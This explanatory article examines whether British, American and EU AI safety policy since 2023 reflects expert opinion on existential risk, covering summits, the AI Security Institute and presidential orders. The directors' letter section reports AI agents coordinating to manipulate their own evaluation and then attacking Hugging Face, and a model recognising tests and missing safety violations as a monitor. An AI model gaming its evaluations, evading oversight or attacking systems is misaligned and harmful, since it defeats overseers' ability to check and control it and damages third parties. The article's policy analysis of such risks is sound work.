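# Do Western governments' AI safety agendas reflect mainstream expert opinion on existential risk?

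## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Philosophers and some computer scientists had discussed the idea for decades before 2023. In May of that year, a group of prominent AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments had each announced an institute to work on the subject. Critics, most of them academics or campaigners, responded with a claim that has changed little since. They argue that Western governments have adopted a view of AI that most researchers do not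 share, and that doing so serves those governments' geopolitical strategy.

### One claim, three propositions

Few critics make the whole claim at once. Deepak P. (2024), of Queen's University Belfast, made part of it early on in *AI Safety*, arguing that the new enthusiasm for AI safety had arisen "at the behest of global governments and corporations", with little involvement by academics. Deepak P. contrasted the British summit, a White House executive order and the two national institutes, all from late 2023, with a series of academic conferences on fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, which had been running since 2018 and used quite different language. The article never mentions existential risk. Deepak P. took official talk of "safety" to mean something closer to quality control and protection against hackers, and complained that safety in this sense leaves discrimination and opaque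 decisions untouched. The article is fair evidence that governments drew their agenda from outside academic AI ethics, but not that the agenda was about extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further, claiming that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "already influencing power dynamics, materializing in policy decisions". Their examples include a 2023 speech by the president of the European Commission, a Californian safety bill that the state's governor rejected, and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who warns of existential risk, to chair a European working group. These are rather different kinds of evidence. They appear in the introduction to a review of 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI, in which the three researchers judged many of the articles' assumptions to be speculative. The review did not measure how far any government had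 adopted the narrative.

Taken together, the critics make three claims: that Western governments have adopted the view that AI threatens human existence, that most researchers do not hold this view, and that adopting it serves geopolitical strategy. On adoption, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, dates the change to 2023 and says that policymakers had previously used "AI risks" to mean documented harms such as discrimination. On opinion, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, concluded from a large survey that few researchers put existential risk first, "despite the prominence given to these risks in media and policy". On strategy, Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe securitisation led by institutions of the Global North. Securitisation means presenting an issue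 as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an American version, in which officials who expected decisive AI to arrive soon concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first.

Evidence for one proposition is not evidence for another. A government might adopt a view that most researchers hold and still gain strategically from it. Another might ignore the view, and then researchers' doubts about it would not explain that government's policy. The strategic proposition does require some degree of adoption, since a view that no government expresses cannot serve any government's ends. It also differs from Kayser-Bril's charge that AI companies promote talk of extinction to escape regulation of present harms. That motive would be commercial, and a government could believe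 the companies without having any geopolitical purpose of its own.

### The vocabulary of risk

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. This definition is still in use. Permanence distinguishes such outcomes from what Bostrom called "endurable" disasters, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover. An existential outcome need not kill anyone. Lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but have no further say over their future, would qualify.

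A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that humanity would survive. Official texts use this term far more often. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British summit, mentions catastrophic harm but never extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk far below extinction, at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

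A legislator who thinks extinction impossible could still vote for this definition, because the world's population is some 160 million times the law's casualty threshold. But a system that escaped its developer and went on to threaten everyone would meet the definition early on, so the law bears on existential risk without naming it. Laws like this are therefore relevant, but they don't prove that a government fears extinction.

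Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. It is one possible route to an existential outcome, but it can also do far less harm. Under California's law, a loss of control that injures one person counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, lawmakers tend to define them by the computing power used in training. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure that President Biden's executive order used. Gupta and Reddie think computing power is a poor guide to danger, because small specialised systems running on modest hardware can also serve as weapons.

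Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. One proposed path to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces this idea to the 1960s and the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many arguments for existential risk rely on superintelligence, recursive self-improvement or both, but the definition of existential risk requires neither. People might gradually lose control to AI systems that are well short of superintelligent. A government that discusses superintelligence may also see it as an opportunity rather than a threat.

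### What counts as adoption, and by whom

Observers disagree about what the same governments have done. Bareis and colleagues find the catastrophe narrative already in policy, while Oldenburg and Papyshev write more cautiously that such narratives have the potential to enter it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper in favour of more state regulation, makes the opposite complaint that existing rules deal piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and "do not address AI as an existential threat". The disagreement is partly about the word "adopt". A leader who quotes a warning in a speech has adopted it in some sense, and so has a parliament that passes a law based on it. This section therefore separates four degrees of adoption.

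| Degree of adoption | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk | An official speech or document reports that some experts fear extinction | Quoting a warning does not commit the speaker to it |
| Accepts it as possible | A government assessment states that extinction or lasting disempowerment could happen | Vague wording may be a compromise between drafters who disagree |
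| Ranks it as a priority | A strategy places it level with or above other AI risks, such as fraud or job losses | "Safety" may head the list while meaning something else |
| Acts on it with money or binding rules | A budget or a law addresses it | The same money or law may answer to lesser risks |

The last degree is the hardest to judge. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a campaign group, cites the Alignment Project as a sign that resources follow the belief in coming superintelligence. The project, supported by British and Canadian state institutes, companies and philanthropic funders, pays for research into keeping AI systems to the goals people set for them. Such research might help prevent extinction, but it would also help with an ordinary AI office assistant that ignores its instructions. The spending shows that governments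 act on loss of control, but only their stated reasons can show whether they have existential risk in mind. The degrees also don't have to come in order, since a ministry can fund such work without anyone having ranked the risk against others.

"Western governments" here means those of Britain and the United States, and the institutions of the European Union, which make law for its member states. "Western" is an imperfect label for the trend. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also lists AI safety institutes in Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, describes a global impulse to treat AI as a security threat. The label also suggests that these governments agree, which they no longer do. By late 2026 the US president was calling warnings about AI risk a hoax,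 while the British prime minister was warning of a dangerous tipping point. Any verdict on adoption therefore needs to specify a government and a date.

### What "mainstream" could mean

Calling concern about existential risk mainstream could mean that most researchers consider an existential catastrophe likely enough to deserve attention, that most rank it first among their worries about AI, or that most want governments to make preventing it a priority.

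A researcher could consistently put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, the median answer in a well-known series of surveys, while naming misinformation as her greatest worry and favouring more research on AI safety. A harm already under way can reasonably trouble her more than a far worse one that she thinks will probably never come. Her views count against the critics if the test is whether she gives the risk a chance worth attention, assuming 5% is enough, but for them if the test is what she worries about most. Her answers only partly show what policy she wants. She would probably welcome public money for safety research, but she might still want ministers to deal with misinformation first.

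If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but named something else as their main worry, newspapers could truthfully report either that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or that no researcher names extinction as the main worry.

People on both sides shift from one sense to another. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reported on the same survey as O'Donovan and colleagues and answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey had asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A person who replies "misinformation" may also worry about extinction, so the question can show how researchers rank their concerns but not how many are concerned about extinction. Karanam does allow that the language of existential risk has spread well beyond its original niche. Others make the opposite mistake by citing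 the signatories of the 2023 statement as experts who expect extinction. The statement, quoted in full in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), calls for reducing the risk but gives no probability, so a signatory might put it at 1%.

### Whose opinion counts

The remaining question is who counts as an expert. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know how the systems work, but most study narrower problems than the future of civilisation. Staff of AI companies see the newest models first, but have money at stake. Safety specialists have spent the most time on the arguments about existential risk, but many entered the field because those arguments had already persuaded them. Social scientists know how institutions use and misuse technology, but often cannot judge what the next model will do. Forecasters are disciplined about probabilities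 and have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, but mostly for events a few months or years ahead.

The answer can depend on which of these groups is chosen. Field asked 111 AI professionals how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A government that consulted only the safety researchers would hear that the risks are not overstated, while one that consulted only the industry staff would hear, on balance, that they are. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research concepts, and suggests that unfamiliarity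 lowers concern. It is equally possible that people who are already worried seek out the literature.

Deepak P.'s contrast between governments and academics depends on a choice of this sort, because the academics in it mainly work on fairness, accountability and social good. Bareis and colleagues found that peer-reviewed articles on existential risk came mostly from computer scientists and engineers, with few from social scientists. They selected the articles by subject, so their finding doesn't show how common concern about existential risk is among computer scientists. But a minister following academic advice could arrive at either agenda, depending on which department gave it.

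The people who answer a survey may also differ from those invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one researcher who ignored an invitation to a survey suggested that those who do reply are more likely to be junior, or keen to have their voices heard. In the same article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that surveys that ask for probabilities treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, when work in the sociology of technology suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain. This is a serious reason to doubt that a figure such as 5% measures the danger. It matters less for the critics' second proposition, which is about what researchers believe and doesn't depend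 on what AI turns out to do.

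## Britain and the AI summits

Kayser-Bril dates the official turn towards existential risk to 2023, but the idea had already appeared in Britain's National AI Strategy, which Boris Johnson's government published in September 2021. The strategy mostly concerned investment, skills and research, though in one sentence the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks but pursues aims they did not intend. On the four degrees of adoption, that counts as accepting the risk as possible. The change in 2023 was that a prime minister began to talk about it.

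### Sunak's warning and its qualifications

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement listed the risks they had discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but it did not commit Sunak to a view on existential risk. Six days later all three executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak replied that people would be concerned by such reports and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. This sequence fits the charge that companies put the subject on the government's agenda, although the 2021 strategy shows that officials already knew about it.

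Sunak set out his own view on 26 October 2023, in a speech at the Royal Society. He started with AI that helps people build chemical or biological weapons, then discussed terrorism, fraud and child abuse, and then what he called "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligence. He read out the extinction statement in full, but said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he raised it because the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did.

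A large enough harm can justify some precaution even when it is unlikely, so Sunak only had to accept that AI might pose an existential risk. He did so more openly than any British leader since. He did not rank this risk first, and he did not propose a law, telling his audience that Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand.

The day before the speech, the government had released papers to prepare delegates for the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* noted that frontier AI then consisted mainly of the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It treated loss of control as one danger among several and reported that experts disagreed sharply about how likely it was. A companion report by the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier systems could pose an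 existential threat, but noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. According to the report, an AI system would have to gain some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, be able to manipulate them, and defeat people's attempts to stop it.

"Cannot be ruled out" is a weak form of acceptance. It leaves anyone who dismisses the risk to disprove it, and very few claims about future technology can be disproved. Still, a government scientific body had considered extinction and declined to call it impossible, which is more than critics could find from most other governments that year.

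### What the Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

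The declaration does mention loss of control over AI, the route by which extinction might come about. The signatories listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of substantial risk. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people set for them. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. One of the summit's round tables dealt with loss of control over frontier AI, but the delegates still left the strongest words out of the declaration. A likely reason is that 28 governments with very different views could all accept "catastrophic" without taking a position on human extinction.

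Read strictly, the declaration does not reach even the lowest degree of adoption for existential risk, although it accepts that catastrophic harm is possible. It also partly supports Deepak P.'s complaint about the summit. The signatories acknowledged fairness, accountability, bias and privacy in one long sentence, but their joint agenda focused on the safety risks of frontier AI. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, develop policies in their own countries, and meet again. None of this was binding, though the summit did lead to an international scientific report on AI safety.

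### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed in a little over two years, and the word "safety" disappeared from their titles immediately.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | The gravest risks it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
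| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks", including systems that evade human oversight |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries, including China and India, without Britain or the United States | Risks to the integrity of information |
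| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries and organisations, including Britain, the United States and China | General wording on secure and trustworthy AI |

The Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea, produced the most specific language on loss of control of any summit in the series. Ministers described AI systems that might evade their safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without human permission. Researchers who fear existential catastrophe worry about these behaviours, but the ministers spoke of severe risks and did not say what the behaviours could ultimately lead to. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks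 below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and no government promised to punish a breach.

In Paris, the French hosts built the programme around AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The final statement praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul but added little to it. The United States declined to sign, after Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Britain also declined but gave different reasons. A government spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. When asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American reasons for not signing.

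If Britain's explanation is true, it refused to sign because the text was too soft on serious risks, and the refusal would be evidence of continued concern. That explanation is open to doubt because Britain, like the United States, signed the New Delhi Declaration the following year, which was no firmer on national security. The Indian hosts had focused mostly on access, skills and economic development, subjects on which poorer countries had felt neglected at the earlier meetings.

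Existential risk faded from the AI summits after May 2024, which counts against the view that Western governments imposed the topic on the world's AI diplomacy. However, the host country shapes the agenda, and neither France nor India, which hosted the later summits, had ever shown much interest in the subject. The later summits therefore show how little other governments wanted to continue what Britain had begun, but they are weaker evidence of opinion in London, where the organisation founded at Bletchley went on working.

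### The AI Security Institute

That organisation began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the November summit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave three kinds of reason for creating it. People can misuse AI, for example to spread disinformation, attack computer networks or help develop chemical weapons. AI can harm society through biased advice or convincing falsehoods. Lastly, "some experts" feared that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences".

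The word "permanent" makes this passage unusually important for the critics' first claim, because permanence is a defining feature of existential risk for Bostrom. The government described such a risk, without using the term, in a document explaining why it was spending money. It attributed the fear to some experts rather than adopting it, and listed it after two other reasons. This evidence suggests that by the end of 2023 Britain had spent money to address a set of risks that included the existential one.

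The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of frontier systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. The Institute's research agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, the manipulation of people and society's resilience. It also covers autonomous systems that might escape oversight and ways to prevent this. The technical work on control goes well beyond what a cybersecurity agency would need. In May 2026, for instance, the Institute published a study of how people currently oversee AI systems and how that oversight could degrade as the systems improve. In the same period, it was measuring the length of hacking tasks that models could complete by themselves, and found that this length was doubling every few months.

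The Institute is well funded by international standards. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the Institute's budget, which is therefore around $80 million. That is a small sum for a government, but it has paid for more than a hundred technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

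On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and that the Institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of its remit. The Institute kept its work on loss of control and dropped the harms that critics of the existential-risk agenda most wanted governments to take seriously. Many observers nevertheless took the change as a retreat from existential risk, because "safety" was the word used by people worried about extinction. Kyle maintained that the Institute's work would not change.

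### The turn of autumn 2026

For its first two years in office after winning the July 2024 election, Labour talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. Its tone changed after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of measures, most of them about computer security. Ministers would extend two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. Officials would plan for major incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision and could spread trouble faster than existing emergency plans allow for. The government also promised to explore stronger legal protection against "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

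This puts loss of control on a list of practical hazards to hospitals and utilities. The concern is with incidents that officials can learn from afterwards, and for which they can collect reports of near misses. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. The October measures might make one less likely, but they treat loss of control as at most a catastrophic risk, not an existential one.

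The AI minister went further in a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan (2026) said Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and should build machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He noted that the public had recently heard extraordinary predictions from AI companies and their employees, and promised to take the warnings extremely seriously. But his examples of what the government had already done were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and a social media ban for under-16s. Both deal with present harms of the kind that critics accuse governments of neglecting.

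The sharpest official warning came from the Institute's directors, who wrote to the prime minister about recursive self-improvement on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The government published the letter the next day. The directors argued that AI companies were handing more of their research to AI while the means of checking what the AI did were getting worse.

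For the first half they relied largely on the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Each OpenAI researcher directed almost six working days of AI labour per day worked, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to a German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). The summary also cites an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. Companies have commercial reasons to report that their products do a lot of work, so the direction of change is easier to trust than the exact numbers.

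The second half drew on the Institute's own tests. It had examined GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, and found that in 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested. A system that recognises a test may behave better during it than at other times, so good results are weaker evidence than they used to be. When testers asked the model to check another system's records for known safety violations, it missed 19% of them, and 51% when it could also read that system's written reasoning. This complicates any plan to have AI supervise AI, and there are already too few people to do this work. ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and that human reviewers looked at about 50 of some 100,000 records that an automated monitor had flagged.

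The letter also described an actual failure in July, when around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. This was a temporary loss of control, because nobody stopped the agents for five days, but it was not an existential event.

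The directors said they remained highly uncertain, but concluded from this evidence that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They described the outcome only as "potentially significant consequences for harm". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further judgement, that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The letter is about loss of control. The passages quoted in news reports do not mention extinction, and ai-monitor remarked on the absence of doomsday rhetoric.

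When the Institute was founded in 2023, the government had hardly any evidence about loss of control and wrote of consequences that might be catastrophic and permanent. Three years later, the Institute had test results and a real incident, and its directors wrote in their letter of significant harm. They were more specific than the government had been about how control might fail, but less specific about the consequences. The letter will terrify readers who already believe that uncontrolled superintelligence would end in extinction, but others can accept every sentence in it and worry about cyberattacks instead.

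### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. According to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), he told them that AI had reached a tipping point and could become seriously harmful. His written statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), tied the danger more closely to AI systems that could build themselves without human control. It also set out what he called a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

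Like Sunak, Burnham said he did not wish to be alarmist, and he added that it was not "all doom". But while Sunak mentioned extinction and told people not to lose sleep over it, Burnham did not mention extinction in his statement and treated the danger as close and urgent. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis over the preceding weekend and planned to call Altman. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023.

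This is the third degree on the scale of adoption, ranking as a priority, but the risk given priority is loss of control. Whether that includes existential risk depends on what Burnham thinks would follow if people lost control permanently. A demand that humans "always" retain control would rule out permanent disempowerment, which is one kind of existential outcome, but it would also rule out a runaway program that somebody switches off after a week. Events at the time suggest that Burnham was also thinking of more immediate dangers. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, to take services offline, and Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. Barker also reported that Narayan advised people two days later to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

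Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host its summit in November 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
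- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Institute's directors had told Burnham, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, which is what the first guardrail requires. A government could meet that requirement only by holding back systems that fail it, and the statement does not propose that. The guardrails on openness and independent checks are more practical, since they resemble rules that other industries already follow. The Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before G20 representatives meet in Miami in mid-December. The compact would also need the consent of the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as ABC News noted in its report on Burnham's appearance.

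### Rules in force and rules promised

Britain has no law specifically governing the development of frontier AI, and no equivalent of California's Senate Bill 53. The Institute examines models with the companies' consent. In his November statement, Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, but the government has no power to require either.

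The government has promised such a power before. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, included an intention to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. No bill followed, and by the summer of 2025 ministers had put it off and were discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright. The bill that Burnham now promises to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules would apply to organisations that AI might harm, but would not require an AI company to test a model or stop training one.

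The October measures might change that, but only slightly. The Cabinet Office committed the government to "explore" strengthening the bill against loss of control and to consider how operators should identify and report serious AI incidents. It left the details to later talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators. An amendment that Burnham announced in November would only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

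Critics therefore complain that Britain cannot decide which risks it wants to regulate. Since 2023 its ministers have cited extinction, growth, national security, copyright, intimate images and self-improving AI as reasons to act or to delay, but only the concerns about familiar harms to individuals have led to binding rules. Sunak's defence was that legislators should understand a technology before they regulate it. Narayan offered a different defence in October. He recalled that Parliament's early nineteenth-century laws to protect child workers achieved little until 1833, when the state hired inspectors to enforce them. On this view, expertise matters more than statutes, and the government did the harder part when it built the Institute. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

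The comparison supports his case less than he supposed. The inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter a factory even if the owner objected, but the Institute has no such right over an AI laboratory. Drawing on the directors' letter, ai-monitor noted that companies now use their most capable models internally for months before any outsider sees them. Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but a company that ignored him would break no British law on frontier AI. Companies can also use a model for substantial work on its successor without ever releasing it.

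The government has gone further on funding than on legislation. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to each. Most of the list concerns attacks that people carry out with AI, and only the testing of frontier AI plainly includes research on systems that might escape control.

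## The United States

American policy on AI safety has changed repeatedly, whereas no British government since 2023 has repudiated its predecessor's work in this area. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that revived one of Biden's ideas in a weaker form, and in September he called the fear that AI might destroy the world a hoax.

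### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Through an executive order, a president can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already granted, but cannot make new law. In the opening paragraph, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation; displace workers; stifle competition; and endanger national security. He did not mention extinction anywhere in the order.

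The strictest provisions covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of these models had to give the Commerce Department their training plans, their precautions against theft of the model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The provisions gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

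The order gave three examples of what made a model dangerous: it might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is loss of control. Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself, until the government wrote its own testing guidance. This duty had legal force, unlike the Seoul ministers' later statement about similar behaviours.

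But these provisions were a small part of the order. Only one of its eight policy sections concerned safety and security, and that section also covered labelling AI-generated content and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Biden also told the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses and workplace surveillance. He ordered guidance against discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, encouraged regulators to use their existing powers against fraud, and had officials examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers. The order has a whole section on civil rights, which is hard to reconcile with Deepak P.'s citing it as a sign that governments discuss AI in quite different language from academics who study fairness.

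The administration's clearest statement on existential risk came in Vice President Kamala Harris's speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023. Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then turned to present harms, and asked whether it was not also existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She accepted that the risk was possible but did not rank it above present harms. Her examples of existential risk were attacks by people using AI, rather than AI systems escaping human control.

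The Biden administration thus reached the second degree of adoption on existential risk. It reached the fourth on loss of control because it imposed a binding duty, though only a duty to report.

### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report after less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI.

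Vance explained the new approach to the Paris summit in February. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

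The US AI Safety Institute had been testing new models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a release from unnecessary caution. He said that censorship and regulation had too often gone on "under the guise of national security" and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier, but Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had chosen the word "security" to signal that the danger was real.

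The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the plan's premise that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and needed to dismantle unnecessary regulation to win. Under the plan, the government's standards agency was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

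However, two of the plan's less noticed recommendations addressed AI risks. It recommended that the renamed Center evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also recommended a research programme on methods of control and on interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do. The plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood, and warned that unpredictable systems would be hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

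Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes Trump's first year as the systematic dismantling of "every meaningful AI safety effort" under Biden. This is slightly overstated, since the testing body survived and the plan assigned it work. Still, no official document of 2025 presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The administration wanted research on controlling AI because the military cannot rely on weapons that behave unpredictably.

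Federal officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee in the spring of 2026 to weaken or abandon bills that would have required safety measures and transparency from AI companies, according to Platformer.

### Mythos and the directives of June 2026

The administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a model that could break into computers. Anthropic developed it in the spring of 2026, and it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release and offered it to about 50 organisations. The White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120, citing security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Axios reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos's abilities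 and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up, so restraining one company would not solve the problem.

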